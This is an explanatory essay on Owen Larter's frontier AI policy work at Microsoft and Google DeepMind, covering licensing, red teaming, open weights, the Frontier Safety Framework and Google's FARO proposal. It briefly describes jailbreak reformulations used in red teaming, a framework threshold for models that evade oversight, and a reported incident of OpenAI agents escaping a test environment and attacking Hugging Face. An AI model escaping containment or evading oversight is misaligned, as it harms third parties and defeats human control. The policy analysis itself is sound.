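# Owen Larter on frontier AI policy at Microsoft and Google DeepMind

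## Owen Larter's roles and what "frontier AI" means

Owen Larter is a policy executive who works on how governments and companies should govern the most advanced AI models. He heads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and previously did related work at Microsoft. He has publicly argued for government licences for the most capable models, written safety rules inside the companies that build them, shared technical standards, and coordination between states. He proposed licensing while at Microsoft and made most of the other arguments while at Google DeepMind.

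All of these ideas apply to "frontier" models, but the word has no settled meaning. Larter has used it in at least two senses.

### From Microsoft to Google DeepMind

Larter began his career working for the Labour Party in Britain, in the office of a justice minister and on several campaigns, according to *Owen Larter*, a World Affairs profile from his Microsoft years. At Microsoft, he led on cybersecurity and data protection in the UK government affairs team. He then became a senior manager in the global government affairs team, where he ran A Cloud for Global Good, an initiative to help countries write policy for cloud computing and the technologies that depend on it, including AI.

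He next worked in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. In November 2023, he introduced himself to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee as the company's Director of Global Responsible AI Public Policy (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He described the job as sharing with governments what Microsoft was learning from its internal programme for finding and reducing AI risks. *Owen Larter*, a fuller and more recent profile by the Ditchley Foundation, credits him with developing Microsoft's frontier AI policy team in that office. He sits on the foundation's programme committee.

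Neither profile dates his move to Google DeepMind, but he was there by 10 December 2025, when the company published *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a blog post with his name on it. The Ditchley Foundation gives him eleven years at Microsoft, which would put his start around 2014, while World Affairs says he did work around the 2016 London mayoral election before joining. Both can be right only if he did that work well before the vote.

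At Google DeepMind he runs policy and public affairs worldwide. His team manages the company's partnerships with governments, and he leads its efforts to shape regulation in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and elsewhere. He therefore both encourages governments to adopt advanced AI and tries to influence how they regulate it. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop safety practices. The Forum does not lobby. Its member companies fund it and send representatives to make up its board, so his seat is an extension of his job at Google.

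Google reorganised DeepMind in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced that Demis Hassabis would become its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu would run it. They did not mention Larter or the policy team. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move into Google's global affairs organisation. It is unclear whether Larter's title or reporting line also changed. Small variations in his printed title don't settle this, because the web page for a June 2026 podcast episode, Frazier and Larter (2026), *Scaling Laws*, gives the title once with the word "Frontier" and once without, and Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Owen Larter*, omits the word.

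### Whose views he gives

A head of policy at a large technology company follows proposed laws, works out with engineers, lawyers and executives what the company wants from those laws, and presents that position to ministers, committees and the press. He also tells the company what governments are likely to demand. The company has usually agreed on the main points before he speaks in public. He may believe everything he says, but outsiders have no good way to tell, so it is safest to read a statement made under a job title as the employer's view.

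At the Lords hearing, one member opened by asking Larter, "How does Microsoft see it?" Another, Lord Foster of Bath, pressed him on whether copyright holders should be paid when their material is used to train a commercial model. Larter did not answer yes or no. He said that models need large datasets, that the EU and Japan make an exception for text and data mining, and that making data hard to obtain would leave training to very large companies. The exchange shows that Microsoft wanted such an exception in British law, but not what Larter himself thinks authors deserve.

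For the same reason, differences between what he said in 2023 and in 2026 may reflect his change of employer rather than a change of mind. Positions he took in both jobs, such as his support for testing models before release, are slightly better evidence of personal conviction. But even this evidence is weak, because Microsoft and Google share many interests and belong to the same industry body.

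The Lords transcript is the best source for his exact words because it is an official, corrected text of evidence given in public and includes the questions. It still has slips, such as a witness list that places him in the "Officer for Responsible AI". The Google DeepMind blog posts establish the company's formal position. He signed the 10 December 2025 post with three colleagues. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which he signed the next day with one colleague, is about joint research with the British government body that tests advanced models. Both posts use "we" throughout, so outsiders can't tell which sentences are his.

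Two records come from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Infinity Compliance's *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind* is a repost of an interview, and its introduction describes the answers as edited excerpts. It is adequate for his general views but unreliable for any argument that depends on a single word. The other record is a transcript of a panel on technical standards, in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently produced by speech-recognition software. It gives his name as "Owen Lauder" and at one point changes OpenAI to "OpenAthens", but his longer explanations are still clear enough from context.

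In *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*, an episode of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* dated 6 March 2026, Allen and Larter discussed what standards are, who develops them and how they relate to the EU's AI Act. In a June podcast episode, Larter and Frazier discussed topics including how policy takes shape inside frontier AI companies. The published summaries of both episodes list topics Larter discussed but not his conclusions.

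### Three meanings of "frontier model"

At the 2023 hearing, Larter sat beside Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy. A member of the Communications and Digital Committee asked Sherman whether existing frontier models were making misinformation worse. Sherman first objected to the term "frontier", saying that the industry had come up with the concept and "nobody can agree on what it is or is not". He wanted work on thresholds that would show when a model creates additional risk.

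Minutes later, Larter used the same term to say which models should need a licence. He meant models "beyond the capabilities of today's models" that may also pose serious risks. On this wording, no model on the market in November 2023 was a frontier model, because a model had to surpass existing ones to qualify.

In India in 2026, an interviewer asked Larter at what point a model becomes "frontier" for the purposes of governance. He replied that definitions matter for the law, but that it is easy to get caught up in semantics. According to Infinity Compliance, he said Google DeepMind loosely thinks of frontier systems as "the most advanced systems that exist at any one point". Danger is no longer part of the definition, but it is why the company keeps testing these systems, since the most advanced ones may develop hazardous abilities.

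The Frontier Model Forum uses its definition to decide which companies may join. It counts a general-purpose model (one built for many kinds of task) as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months", based on either performance benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore qualify without beating newer ones. The Forum made the test broad so that more organisations could take part.

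An invented example shows how much the three differ. Suppose a single score from 0 to 100 measures everything a model can do. A company finishes training a model, Cedar, which scores 80. The best model on the market scores 70 and came out over a year ago. The company releases Cedar, and eight months later a competitor releases Larch, which scores 90. No other notable models come out.

| Is Cedar a frontier model? | Larter's 2023 wording | Larter's February 2026 wording | Forum membership test |
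| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained but not yet released | Yes, if it may also pose serious risks | Yes | Yes |
| 3 months after release | No, it is now one of "today's models" | Yes | Yes |
| 9 months after release | No | No, Larch is ahead | Yes, Larch has been out for only a month |
| 21 months after release | No | No | No, Larch has been out for over a year |

Cedar leaves the first category on the day it is released, the second when a competitor overtakes it, and the third a year after that, even though Cedar itself never changes.

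In the table, "today" in the 2023 wording means the current date, whenever the definition is applied. That reading suits a licence that a developer must obtain before release, but it would make no sense as a rule for models already in use. If "today" permanently means November 2023, models never leave the category and each stronger release adds to it, so it will eventually include models that nobody would call advanced. Larter did not say which meaning he intended, but legislators would have to specify one in a statute.

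The 2026 wording is also loose about how many models it covers, since "the most advanced systems" could mean only the top model or the best five. Models also do not have a single score. One may lead at writing software and trail at biology, and the Forum's definition does not specify how many benchmarks a model must lead on.

Each of the three definitions can still suit its own purpose. A vague definition is good enough for a laboratory deciding which of its models to monitor, and a membership group can use a broad one. Licensing needs a more precise definition, because a company on the wrong side of the line would be breaking the law. Larter's warning about semantics is fair when applied to monitoring, but much less persuasive when applied to the kind of licensing rule he had asked for in 2023.

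All three definitions also have a problem that better drafting would not fix. They rank a model against other models, but the harm a model can do depends on its abilities. If Cedar could usefully help someone make a biological weapon when it was released, it can still do so 21 months later, when it is on nobody's list. One answer is to set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, regardless of a model's rank, which is close to what Sherman was asking for.

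### Red teaming and open-weight models

Finding out whether a model has such abilities takes testing, much of it red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model do harmful or forbidden things. A tester might ask for instructions that the model should refuse to give, then ask again as a story, in another language, or in innocent-looking pieces. When one of these works, the developer changes the training or adds a filter, and the testers try again. Sherman told the peers that Meta had done this with Llama 2, its language model, using its own experts on privacy, safety and biological weapons as well as people from outside the company.

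Red teaming is open-ended, and its results depend on the testers' skill and patience. It can expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but a failure to find any proves little, because more inventive testers might succeed. Developers therefore also run systematic evaluations, which give every model the same tasks so that the results can be compared. Larter acknowledged in 2023 that neither method was mature. He pointed out that the transformer, the design behind large language models, dated only from 2017 and that safety work still had progress to make.

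How much a missed weakness matters depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it through an app or a paid connection. It can then add filters, block a user or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model, alter it and pass copies on. In 2023 both witnesses called this "open source", a term that strictly covers more than the weights, such as the code and the freedom to reuse it.

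Sherman gave a good example of the effect of publishing the weights. Meta's first Llama model needed a great deal of computing power when it came out, and outside developers then got it to run on a laptop. He presented this as a benefit, which it plainly is for small businesses and researchers. But publishing the weights also means that the original developer no longer decides who runs the model or with what safeguards. The Bishop of Leeds asked the witnesses about a remark by Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". When the committee's chair asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model, Sherman mainly answered that companies should think about this before release.

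Larter said it "may likely not be appropriate" to open source highly capable frontier models, but he did not oppose open release in general and noted that Microsoft publishes some models itself. How many models his reservation covers depends on how one interprets his use of "frontier." Under his 2023 wording, the question of whether a model counts as frontier comes up once, just before release, which is also the last point at which a developer can decide to keep the weights private.

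## Licensing frontier models: his evidence to the UK Parliament for Microsoft in 2023

In 2023 no British law required a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, whether it kept the weights private or published them. Larter told the Lords committee that the most capable future models should need a licence, and so should the data centres that train and run them. He said existing law could deal with the products built on these models.

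He called this a "regulatory architecture that maps to the technology architecture". One company may run the computers behind a chatbot, another may train the model, and a third may build it into a product. Under the scheme, each would follow rules suited to its job.

### Microsoft's licensing plan

The scheme was Microsoft's, and its white paper *Governing AI*, dated 25 May 2023, had set out the same three layers almost six months before the hearing. A week before the paper came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Congress for a licensing regime. Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer OpenAI used to develop its GPT models, endorsed his call and proposed a new government agency to run the regime.

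Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the same case at a British technology conference. He compared powerful models to aeroplanes and buses and said they would probably have to pass a safety review, according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. In July, when the White House was collecting voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, Microsoft (2023) made an additional commitment to support licensing.

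The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit, and released the replies on 27 October (UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). In its reply, Microsoft backed a "globally coordinated licensing regime". It also described a board it had run with OpenAI since 2021. When a model crosses capability thresholds agreed by the two companies, their staff prepare a file on its risks and the board reviews it before release. GPT-4 went through this process, which looks a lot like a licence application, except that the companies are judging a product they want to sell.

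Larter briefly outlined this plan in his spoken evidence. The table separates what he told the peers from the details in Microsoft's May and July documents.

| Layer | Larter's evidence | Details from Microsoft's documents | Left undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | No licence. Existing regulators apply existing law, sector by sector | Regulators need more AI expertise | Who handles problems that fall between regulators |
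| Highly capable models | The developer needs a licence. It must test and red-team the model, address the risks it finds, guard against theft and share information with governments | Notice before large training runs, outside testers, checkpoints along the way, monitoring after release | Which models count, and what test result is good enough |
| Data centres | The operator needs a licence and "top-of-the-range" security | Physical security, safety systems, possibly export controls, checks on some customers | The exact security standard, and who keeps customer records |

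Larter did not tell the committee who should issue the licences. He also spoke mainly about what a developer must show before release, while the white paper called for a licence for training as well. This is a big difference for developers, because a training licence lets the government stop a model from being built.

### One developer's path through the scheme

Suppose a regulator requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is invented, since Microsoft's documents do not give one. A company called Fenwick plans to train a model, Plover, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

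Fenwick notifies the regulator and assesses what dangerous abilities Plover might develop. It then rents computers in a licensed data centre, or builds its own data centre and applies for a licence for it. The operator checks who Fenwick is and may have to report the training run, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid notifying the regulator.

At a checkpoint, testers find that an early version of Plover gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. Fenwick changes the training, adds filters and brings in outside experts to test the model again. It takes the results to the regulator, which licenses Plover for certain uses. A bank then builds a mortgage tool on it. The bank doesn't need an AI licence, but the law still forbids it to discriminate by race or gender. Fenwick has to keep watching for problems that the testers missed.

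The regulator's decision is the difficult step. Larter said a developer should show that it had "very thoroughly tested" the model and addressed any risks it found. Suppose Fenwick's filters now stop 99 out of 100 cyberattack requests. Neither Larter's evidence nor the white paper settles whether that is good enough, and in 2023 the science didn't either. The government's chief scientific adviser told the same inquiry that AI had no tests equivalent to even the first stage of a medical trial, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

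The threshold can also miss dangerous models. A year later, a competitor finds a way to train a model as capable and dangerous as Plover with a quarter of the computing. Its run takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the limit, so it needs no licence. Microsoft acknowledged this weakness and suggested starting with a computing threshold, because computing is easy to measure, and soon replacing it with one based on what a model can do.

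A capability threshold would catch both models, but nobody can measure what a model can do until at least part of its training is over, so a regulator deciding whether Fenwick may start would have to rely on a forecast. Checkpoints would let the regulator step in partway through training, but it would still not know in advance which companies need to apply. A workable law would probably have to use both thresholds, with computing determining who must give notice and capability determining whether a model can be released.

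### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Sherman, giving evidence for Meta, agreed with most of what Larter said but questioned the licence. He said advance approval works for companies the size of Microsoft or Meta, but smaller ones could not manage the overhead.

He preferred requiring companies to assess their own models before release. A company whose model crossed a threshold would have to meet agreed standards and document that it had. Baroness Harding of Winscombe compared this to company accounts, which follow a standard form although the government does not sign off each set. Sherman said that was "exactly right", and that a regulator could then "come behind" and check the work.

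Fenwick would have to do much of the same testing under either system. The main difference is that licensing keeps Plover off the market until the regulator agrees, whereas Sherman's alternative lets Fenwick release it as soon as it finishes its own assessment. A six-month delay that would hardly affect Microsoft could bankrupt a start-up, so his objection has some force even if the testing costs are identical.

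But inspection after release only works if someone can still fix any problems it finds. Developers can't recall open-weight models, which Sherman's employer was publishing, so his alternative is weakest for them.

Larter's proposal also suited Microsoft, which rents out the kind of data centre that would need a licence. Its white paper describes one in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, built exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft wrote that smaller operators could qualify and that developers could build their own licensed facilities, but few start-ups could afford to build one.

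Other companies had raised the competition problem months before the hearing. In July 2023, Axios reported that Stability AI was wary of any licence that let only "a handful of firms" continue advanced research. IBM called licensing an enormous obstacle. Both IBM and Google, where Larter now works, preferred to rely on the expertise of existing agencies.

Microsoft answered that the regime would cover only a "small number" of very advanced models. This is a good answer for the many small companies that build products on somebody else's model, since they would never have to apply. It is a much weaker answer for a start-up that wants to train its own frontier model and compete with Microsoft's partner. The number of models covered could also grow. If the computing threshold stayed fixed, more developers would cross it each year as chips improved, so the regulator would have to keep raising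 it to keep the number small.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, criticised licensing more thoroughly. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, broadcasters gradually got rid of the public duties attached to their licences but kept the protection from competitors. He expected the same to happen with AI licences.

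The comparison is only partly fair. The government has to limit how many stations it licenses because two can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, but it could license every AI developer that passes the tests. The point about duties is stronger, because a few wealthy licence holders would have the motive and the money to lobby for weaker conditions.

The Brookings article also compared freely available models to pirate radio. Licensing the most advanced systems would not stop somebody from using a smaller open model for fraud. Licensed data centres might stop a "pirate" from training a frontier model, which takes a lot of computing, but not from running a small one on a laptop. Microsoft deliberately left smaller models out, so the disagreement is about which harms matter most. Larter's examples were cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the article focused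 more on fraud and discrimination. It called for a new agency to enforce standards of behaviour on every AI provider, without licences.

### Open models and the recall question

Larter said companies would have to think very carefully before open-sourcing the next generation of highly capable models, which someone might use to carry out a cyberattack or "more easily synthesise a bioweapon".

The licensing plan was stricter than that. A diagram in Microsoft's white paper shows regulators licensing powerful models for "permitted uses in a licensed AI data center". Fenwick could not publish Plover's weights and comply with such a licence, so the scheme as drawn would rule out open release for every model above the threshold. Larter did not tell the committee this, and nobody asked him about it.

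Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, asked whether a company could stop or recall a model that proved unsafe. PC Gamer complained that Sherman had not answered directly and that Larter had not responded at all, though it conceded that the session was short of time.

The Communications and Digital Committee transcript supports the criticism of Sherman better than the criticism of Larter. Sherman did answer at some length, saying that it depended on the technology and how people were using it, and then listing Meta's guide to responsible use, filters on what a model produces, acceptable use policies and licence terms. These can reduce the harm from an unsafe model, but none of them is a way to recall it. Baroness Stowell then said she would move on unless there was "something really exciting that is different" to add, and Larter replied, "Please."

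Larter was not dodging the question, since he had been invited to be brief. But he missed an opportunity, because the ability to withdraw a hosted model is one of the best arguments for the controlled release he was recommending.

### Liability and copyright

Baroness Harding also asked who should be liable when something goes wrong and several companies were involved. Larter said responsibility should run "across the value chain". He said a developer should be open about what its model can and cannot do, and a company that builds a product with that model should answer for how and where it uses the product.

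Larter's principle works well when somebody has obviously failed. Fenwick is to blame if it hides a known defect, and the bank is to blame if it ignores a clear warning. But the principle doesn't settle who should pay if Fenwick disclosed everything it knew and the bank tested carefully, yet the mortgage tool still rejected people unlawfully because of a flaw deep in the model.

Microsoft argued in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that developers could not reduce the risks of the many later uses of their models that they would barely see. A BT executive feared that her company would have to answer for a model without knowing how the developer had trained or tested it. Professor John McDermid told the committee that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made an error, such as poor maintenance. The committee asked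 for a legal review.

Larter wanted copyright law to help developers. He supported a recommendation in the Vallance report, a review for the British government, to clarify that the law has an exception for text and data mining, and mentioned that the United States, Israel and South Korea had similar arrangements. Lord Foster of Bath argued that British law lets people copy text and data for non-commercial analysis, but that a company training a commercial model needs to buy a licence. If he was right, a commercial exception would change the law rather than clarify it, and authors could no longer demand payment for this use. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* took both witnesses to be arguing for a change.

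Larter also pointed to Microsoft's promise to take on the legal risk if somebody sued a customer over material its Copilot products generated. Lord Foster welcomed the promise but said it concerned what a model produces, while he was asking about the works used to train it.

Larter's warning that scarce data would favour very large companies resembled what Sherman had said about licences a few minutes earlier. Larter could reasonably reply that everyone who trains a model must pay for data, while a licence would affect only a few. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face both, and his evidence offered help with only one.

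### What happened to the proposal

The committee published its report in February 2024. It summarised Larter's evidence in one sentence, saying that he supported different requirements at each layer of the technology, and did not adopt his licensing regime. It concluded that extensive legislation aimed only at large language models was "not currently appropriate", because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too high.

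The committee did want mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. It also asked for accredited standards and common auditing methods, which are closer to what Sherman and Baroness Harding had discussed. The peers were plainly worried about companies shaping the rules to suit themselves. They noted that developers of open and closed models were each seeking regulation that favoured them, and told the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

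The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided with Lord Foster on copyright, saying that some technology firms were using protected work without permission and making vast sums from it. After the government replied, the committee called the government's work on the issue "inadequate and deteriorating".

Britain still had no general system for approving AI models before release by the summer of 2026. In a Lords debate that June recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker said the government had "hesitated" over AI safety legislation and asked whether it would make developers test high-risk systems before deployment.

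It's unclear whether Microsoft still supports licensing. An undated British edition of its white paper, *Governing AI*, published after the 2023 summit, still backed the idea. That edition kept the diagram with licensed models and data centres, and proposed that countries agree to licensing through a voluntary G7 code and then write it into their own systems. But where the original had called for "new regulations and licensing" for highly capable models, the matching sentence in the British edition called only for new regulations. This may just be editing. The bigger question is whether Microsoft would support an actual bill. Paul Barrett of New York University warned in Axios in 2023 that companies might welcome regulation in general and then object to every specific proposal.

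It is also unclear whether Larter himself still favours licensing. Google has since proposed a different body, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the US government would oversee.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now in the US Congress, is the closest match to Larter's 2023 model licence. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). The bill is one of three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Under an approval rule, which Larter proposed and Sherman opposed, the developer has to wait for officials to agree, whereas a power to block only works if officials act in time to stop a release.

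None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so Schiff would have to reintroduce his.

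## Testing, safety frameworks and standards: his case at Google DeepMind

At Microsoft, Larter had called for government permission to be required before models are released. His published statements for Google DeepMind are mostly about how companies should test their models.

In India in February 2026, an interviewer asked Larter how he prioritised near-term harms against "longer-term existential concerns". He saw "a little bit of a danger in segmenting different risks", according to Infinity Compliance. He wanted companies to handle all of them the same way: study what a model can and cannot do, work with partners to learn what happens when people use it, test it for risks, and add safeguards before release. His examples included child safety, performance in different languages, cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also expected the rules to keep changing, because AI governance is "never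 going to be a solved problem".

This is reasonable advice about method, but he was asked about priorities and didn't really answer. A company with 100 testers still has to decide how many study children's conversations with chatbots and how many study biological weapons. The evidence also differs, because a company can learn about harm to children from real incidents but has to rely on simulations and expert judgement for an AI-assisted biological attack.

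Larter made a related argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In a podcast interview paraphrased by The American Bazaar, he compared them with the early internet, where open standards had helped growth and trust. The comparison works well for compatibility, since agents from different companies will need a common way to identify themselves and exchange instructions, but less well for safety. A computer that didn't follow the internet's basic standards couldn't connect, so those standards needed little outside enforcement. An agent that hasn't been through a security test will still run, and may reach customers sooner, so a customer, an insurer or a government has to require the test.

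### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Larter's main example of testing in practice is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. He said the company was proud to have "moved early" with it. The company published the first version in May 2024 and was the third frontier developer to adopt such a framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI.

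The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. To set a level, staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the use of AI to speed up or automate AI research.

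That version, numbered 3.1 and dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The aim was to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). One new level covers weapons of mass destruction. The other covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

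Version 3.1 also recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach a Critical Capability Level for misuse. Google starts from the second level of a security scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. These defences include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour.

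The GovAI review welcomed both changes but pointed out that Google does not explain where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins. Without that boundary, outsiders can't check whether Google has put a model in the right category.

### Following one cyber capability

A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. This is the only capability level for cyber, which has no Tracked Capability Level.

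Suppose Google is testing a model called Kestrel on 40 simulated attack tasks. Google's experts think a model that completes 30 of them would reach the Critical Capability Level, and new models have never gained more than 8 tasks between full assessments. The experts therefore set an alert threshold at 22, because a successor to a model with that score might reach 30 before the next full assessment. These numbers are invented, since the framework contains no pass marks.

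Kestrel completes 24 tasks, using the kind of software tools and extra computing time that a determined attacker might give it. Because Kestrel has passed the alert threshold, Google must assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google can adjust the alert threshold instead if it decides that Kestrel is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

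The buffer of 8 tasks is large enough only if progress continues at its past speed. If models start gaining 12 tasks between assessments, a model that scores 20 will not set off an alert, and the next will score 32, which is past the critical level. To account for this, Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold when progress speeds up.

Suppose a later version of Kestrel completes 31 tasks, and Google concludes that it has reached the critical level. Google then has to protect the weights, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. It also has to reduce the risk from ordinary users, for example by training Kestrel to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and verifying users' identities. Staff try to defeat these safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews the safety case before Google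 releases the model to outsiders. If Google finds a serious, unresolved risk to public safety, it "aims", but does not promise, to share relevant information with the authorities.

Google can also take competitors into account. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may decide that releasing Kestrel adds little risk. It can use similar reasoning to accept weaker security than it recommends. This makes sense for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges the problem, writing that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

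Another weakness of the cyber rules is that they require safeguards on a model's use only for external releases, because Google classes cyber as a misuse risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had told them to. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the incident. Google would consider behaviour like this under its separate rules on misalignment, which can require monitoring of "high-risk" internal uses. Google's examples are building security systems and automating AI research, and it is unclear whether an internal test of a model's hacking skills would count.

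### Who decides, and what happens if Google breaks its rules

Google leaves the decision to release Kestrel to an "appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. This could be a committee of safety specialists or a group of executives responsible for the product, and those groups might well reach different decisions about the same safety case. The GovAI review criticized Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may also consult outside experts, but it doesn't commit to when it will do so or what they will see.

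The framework sets no penalty for breaking it. Google reviews its own compliance at least once a year, reports to its own governance bodies, and can change the framework afterwards.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, adds outside pressure by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But flexible promises are difficult to break, so if Google gives Kestrel less security than its framework recommends, it can still comply by deciding that the lower level is adequate.

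### How a company's test can become a legal benchmark

Larter told his interviewer in India that he was heartened by the attention to "standardised best practises" for testing. Companies need them because results depend on how a test is run. Suppose Kestrel has a 20% chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will probably record a failure, while one that gives it ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Even if both report their results honestly, a government would learn very little by comparing them.

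A shared standard would fix how many attempts the model gets, what tools and computing time it has, and how testers report the score. The Frontier Model Forum, on whose board Larter sits, does some of the early work. It identifies good practices, helps develop standards, does safety research, and helps companies share information with each other and with governments, universities and civil society. It concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. The June 2026 podcast by Frazier and Larter also covered the Forum's role.

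The Forum can recommend ten attempts, but it is an industry association, so its recommendation isn't law. A formal body such as the International Organization for Standardization could turn the recommendation into a technical standard. Companies could still ignore the standard unless a contract or a law gave them a reason to follow it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify details such as how many times to run a cyber test. European standards bodies can write those details at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts the standard and a developer follows it, regulators presume that the developer has met the legal duties the standard covers. A developer that uses a different method has to show that the method is good enough. Until such a standard exists, developers can use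 an official code of practice to show that they comply.

A committee that chooses whether a test uses one attempt or ten may in practice decide what the law requires. Companies like Google have the most experience running these tests, so they will supply many of the experts. Larter's March 2026 podcast with Allen covered the relationship between standards and the Act.

### Google's proposal for a new regulator

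Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes that FARO develop these standards and oversee audits in the United States. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the plan and has defended it in public.

FARO is best treated as Walker's and Google's proposal, not Larter's. Google says it drew on DeepMind's work on frontier governance, which is Larter's field, but that doesn't show what he thinks of the proposal. The plan is also in slight tension with his warning about segmenting risks. Google separates frontier AI from "widely-deployed" AI, such as everyday chatbots, and says the two need "different regulatory regimes". FARO would deal with cyberattacks and weapons, while existing laws, amended where necessary, would deal with child safety. The two positions are compatible if Larter was talking only about how companies test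 models.

Google modeled FARO mainly on private bodies that regulate an industry under government supervision, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of FARO. Until officials or FARO produced a test based on dangerous abilities, "frontier model" could mean any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

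Each member would publish its own safety framework. Before releasing a significantly new model, it would formally declare to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Independent auditors would check once a year whether the member had followed its procedures. Once FARO had agreed on technical standards, auditors could also examine the models themselves.

The plan differs from the licensing scheme Larter defended for Microsoft on nearly every practical question.

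| | Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan | Google's 2026 FARO plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the rules? | A government agency | FARO, with company representatives and independent directors on its board, subject to a federal veto |
| Who decides on a release? | The agency | At first the developer, after making its declaration to FARO |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, unless the agency charges fees. Developers pay to comply | The industry |
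| Who enforces the rules? | The agency, by refusing a licence | FARO, under federal supervision. Google does not specify penalties |

Suppose Google releases Kestrel in February and the auditors arrive in November. They review a standard set of documents and discover that Google never finished the safety case for Kestrel, which has been on the market for nine months. Google can correct the problem before the auditors finalise their report, which then goes confidentially to FARO. Under a licensing scheme, the agency could have asked for the safety case in January and refused permission to release Kestrel until it arrived.

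It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compares FARO to bodies that enforce "binding rules on their members", but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary". Perhaps Google wants to start with voluntary audits and make them compulsory later, but it has given no timetable.

Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, published his own version in July. The organisation he proposed would test models itself, and companies would submit them at least 30 days before release, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Testing would be voluntary at first and could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States once the tests had proved effective. It would then closely resemble licensing, except that an industry-funded body would do the testing. Testing would also catch the problem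 with Kestrel before release, which Google's annual audit would not.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, and the heads of several other technology companies praised it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the AI safety organisation LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests mandatory. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA.

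### Should companies help set their own tests?

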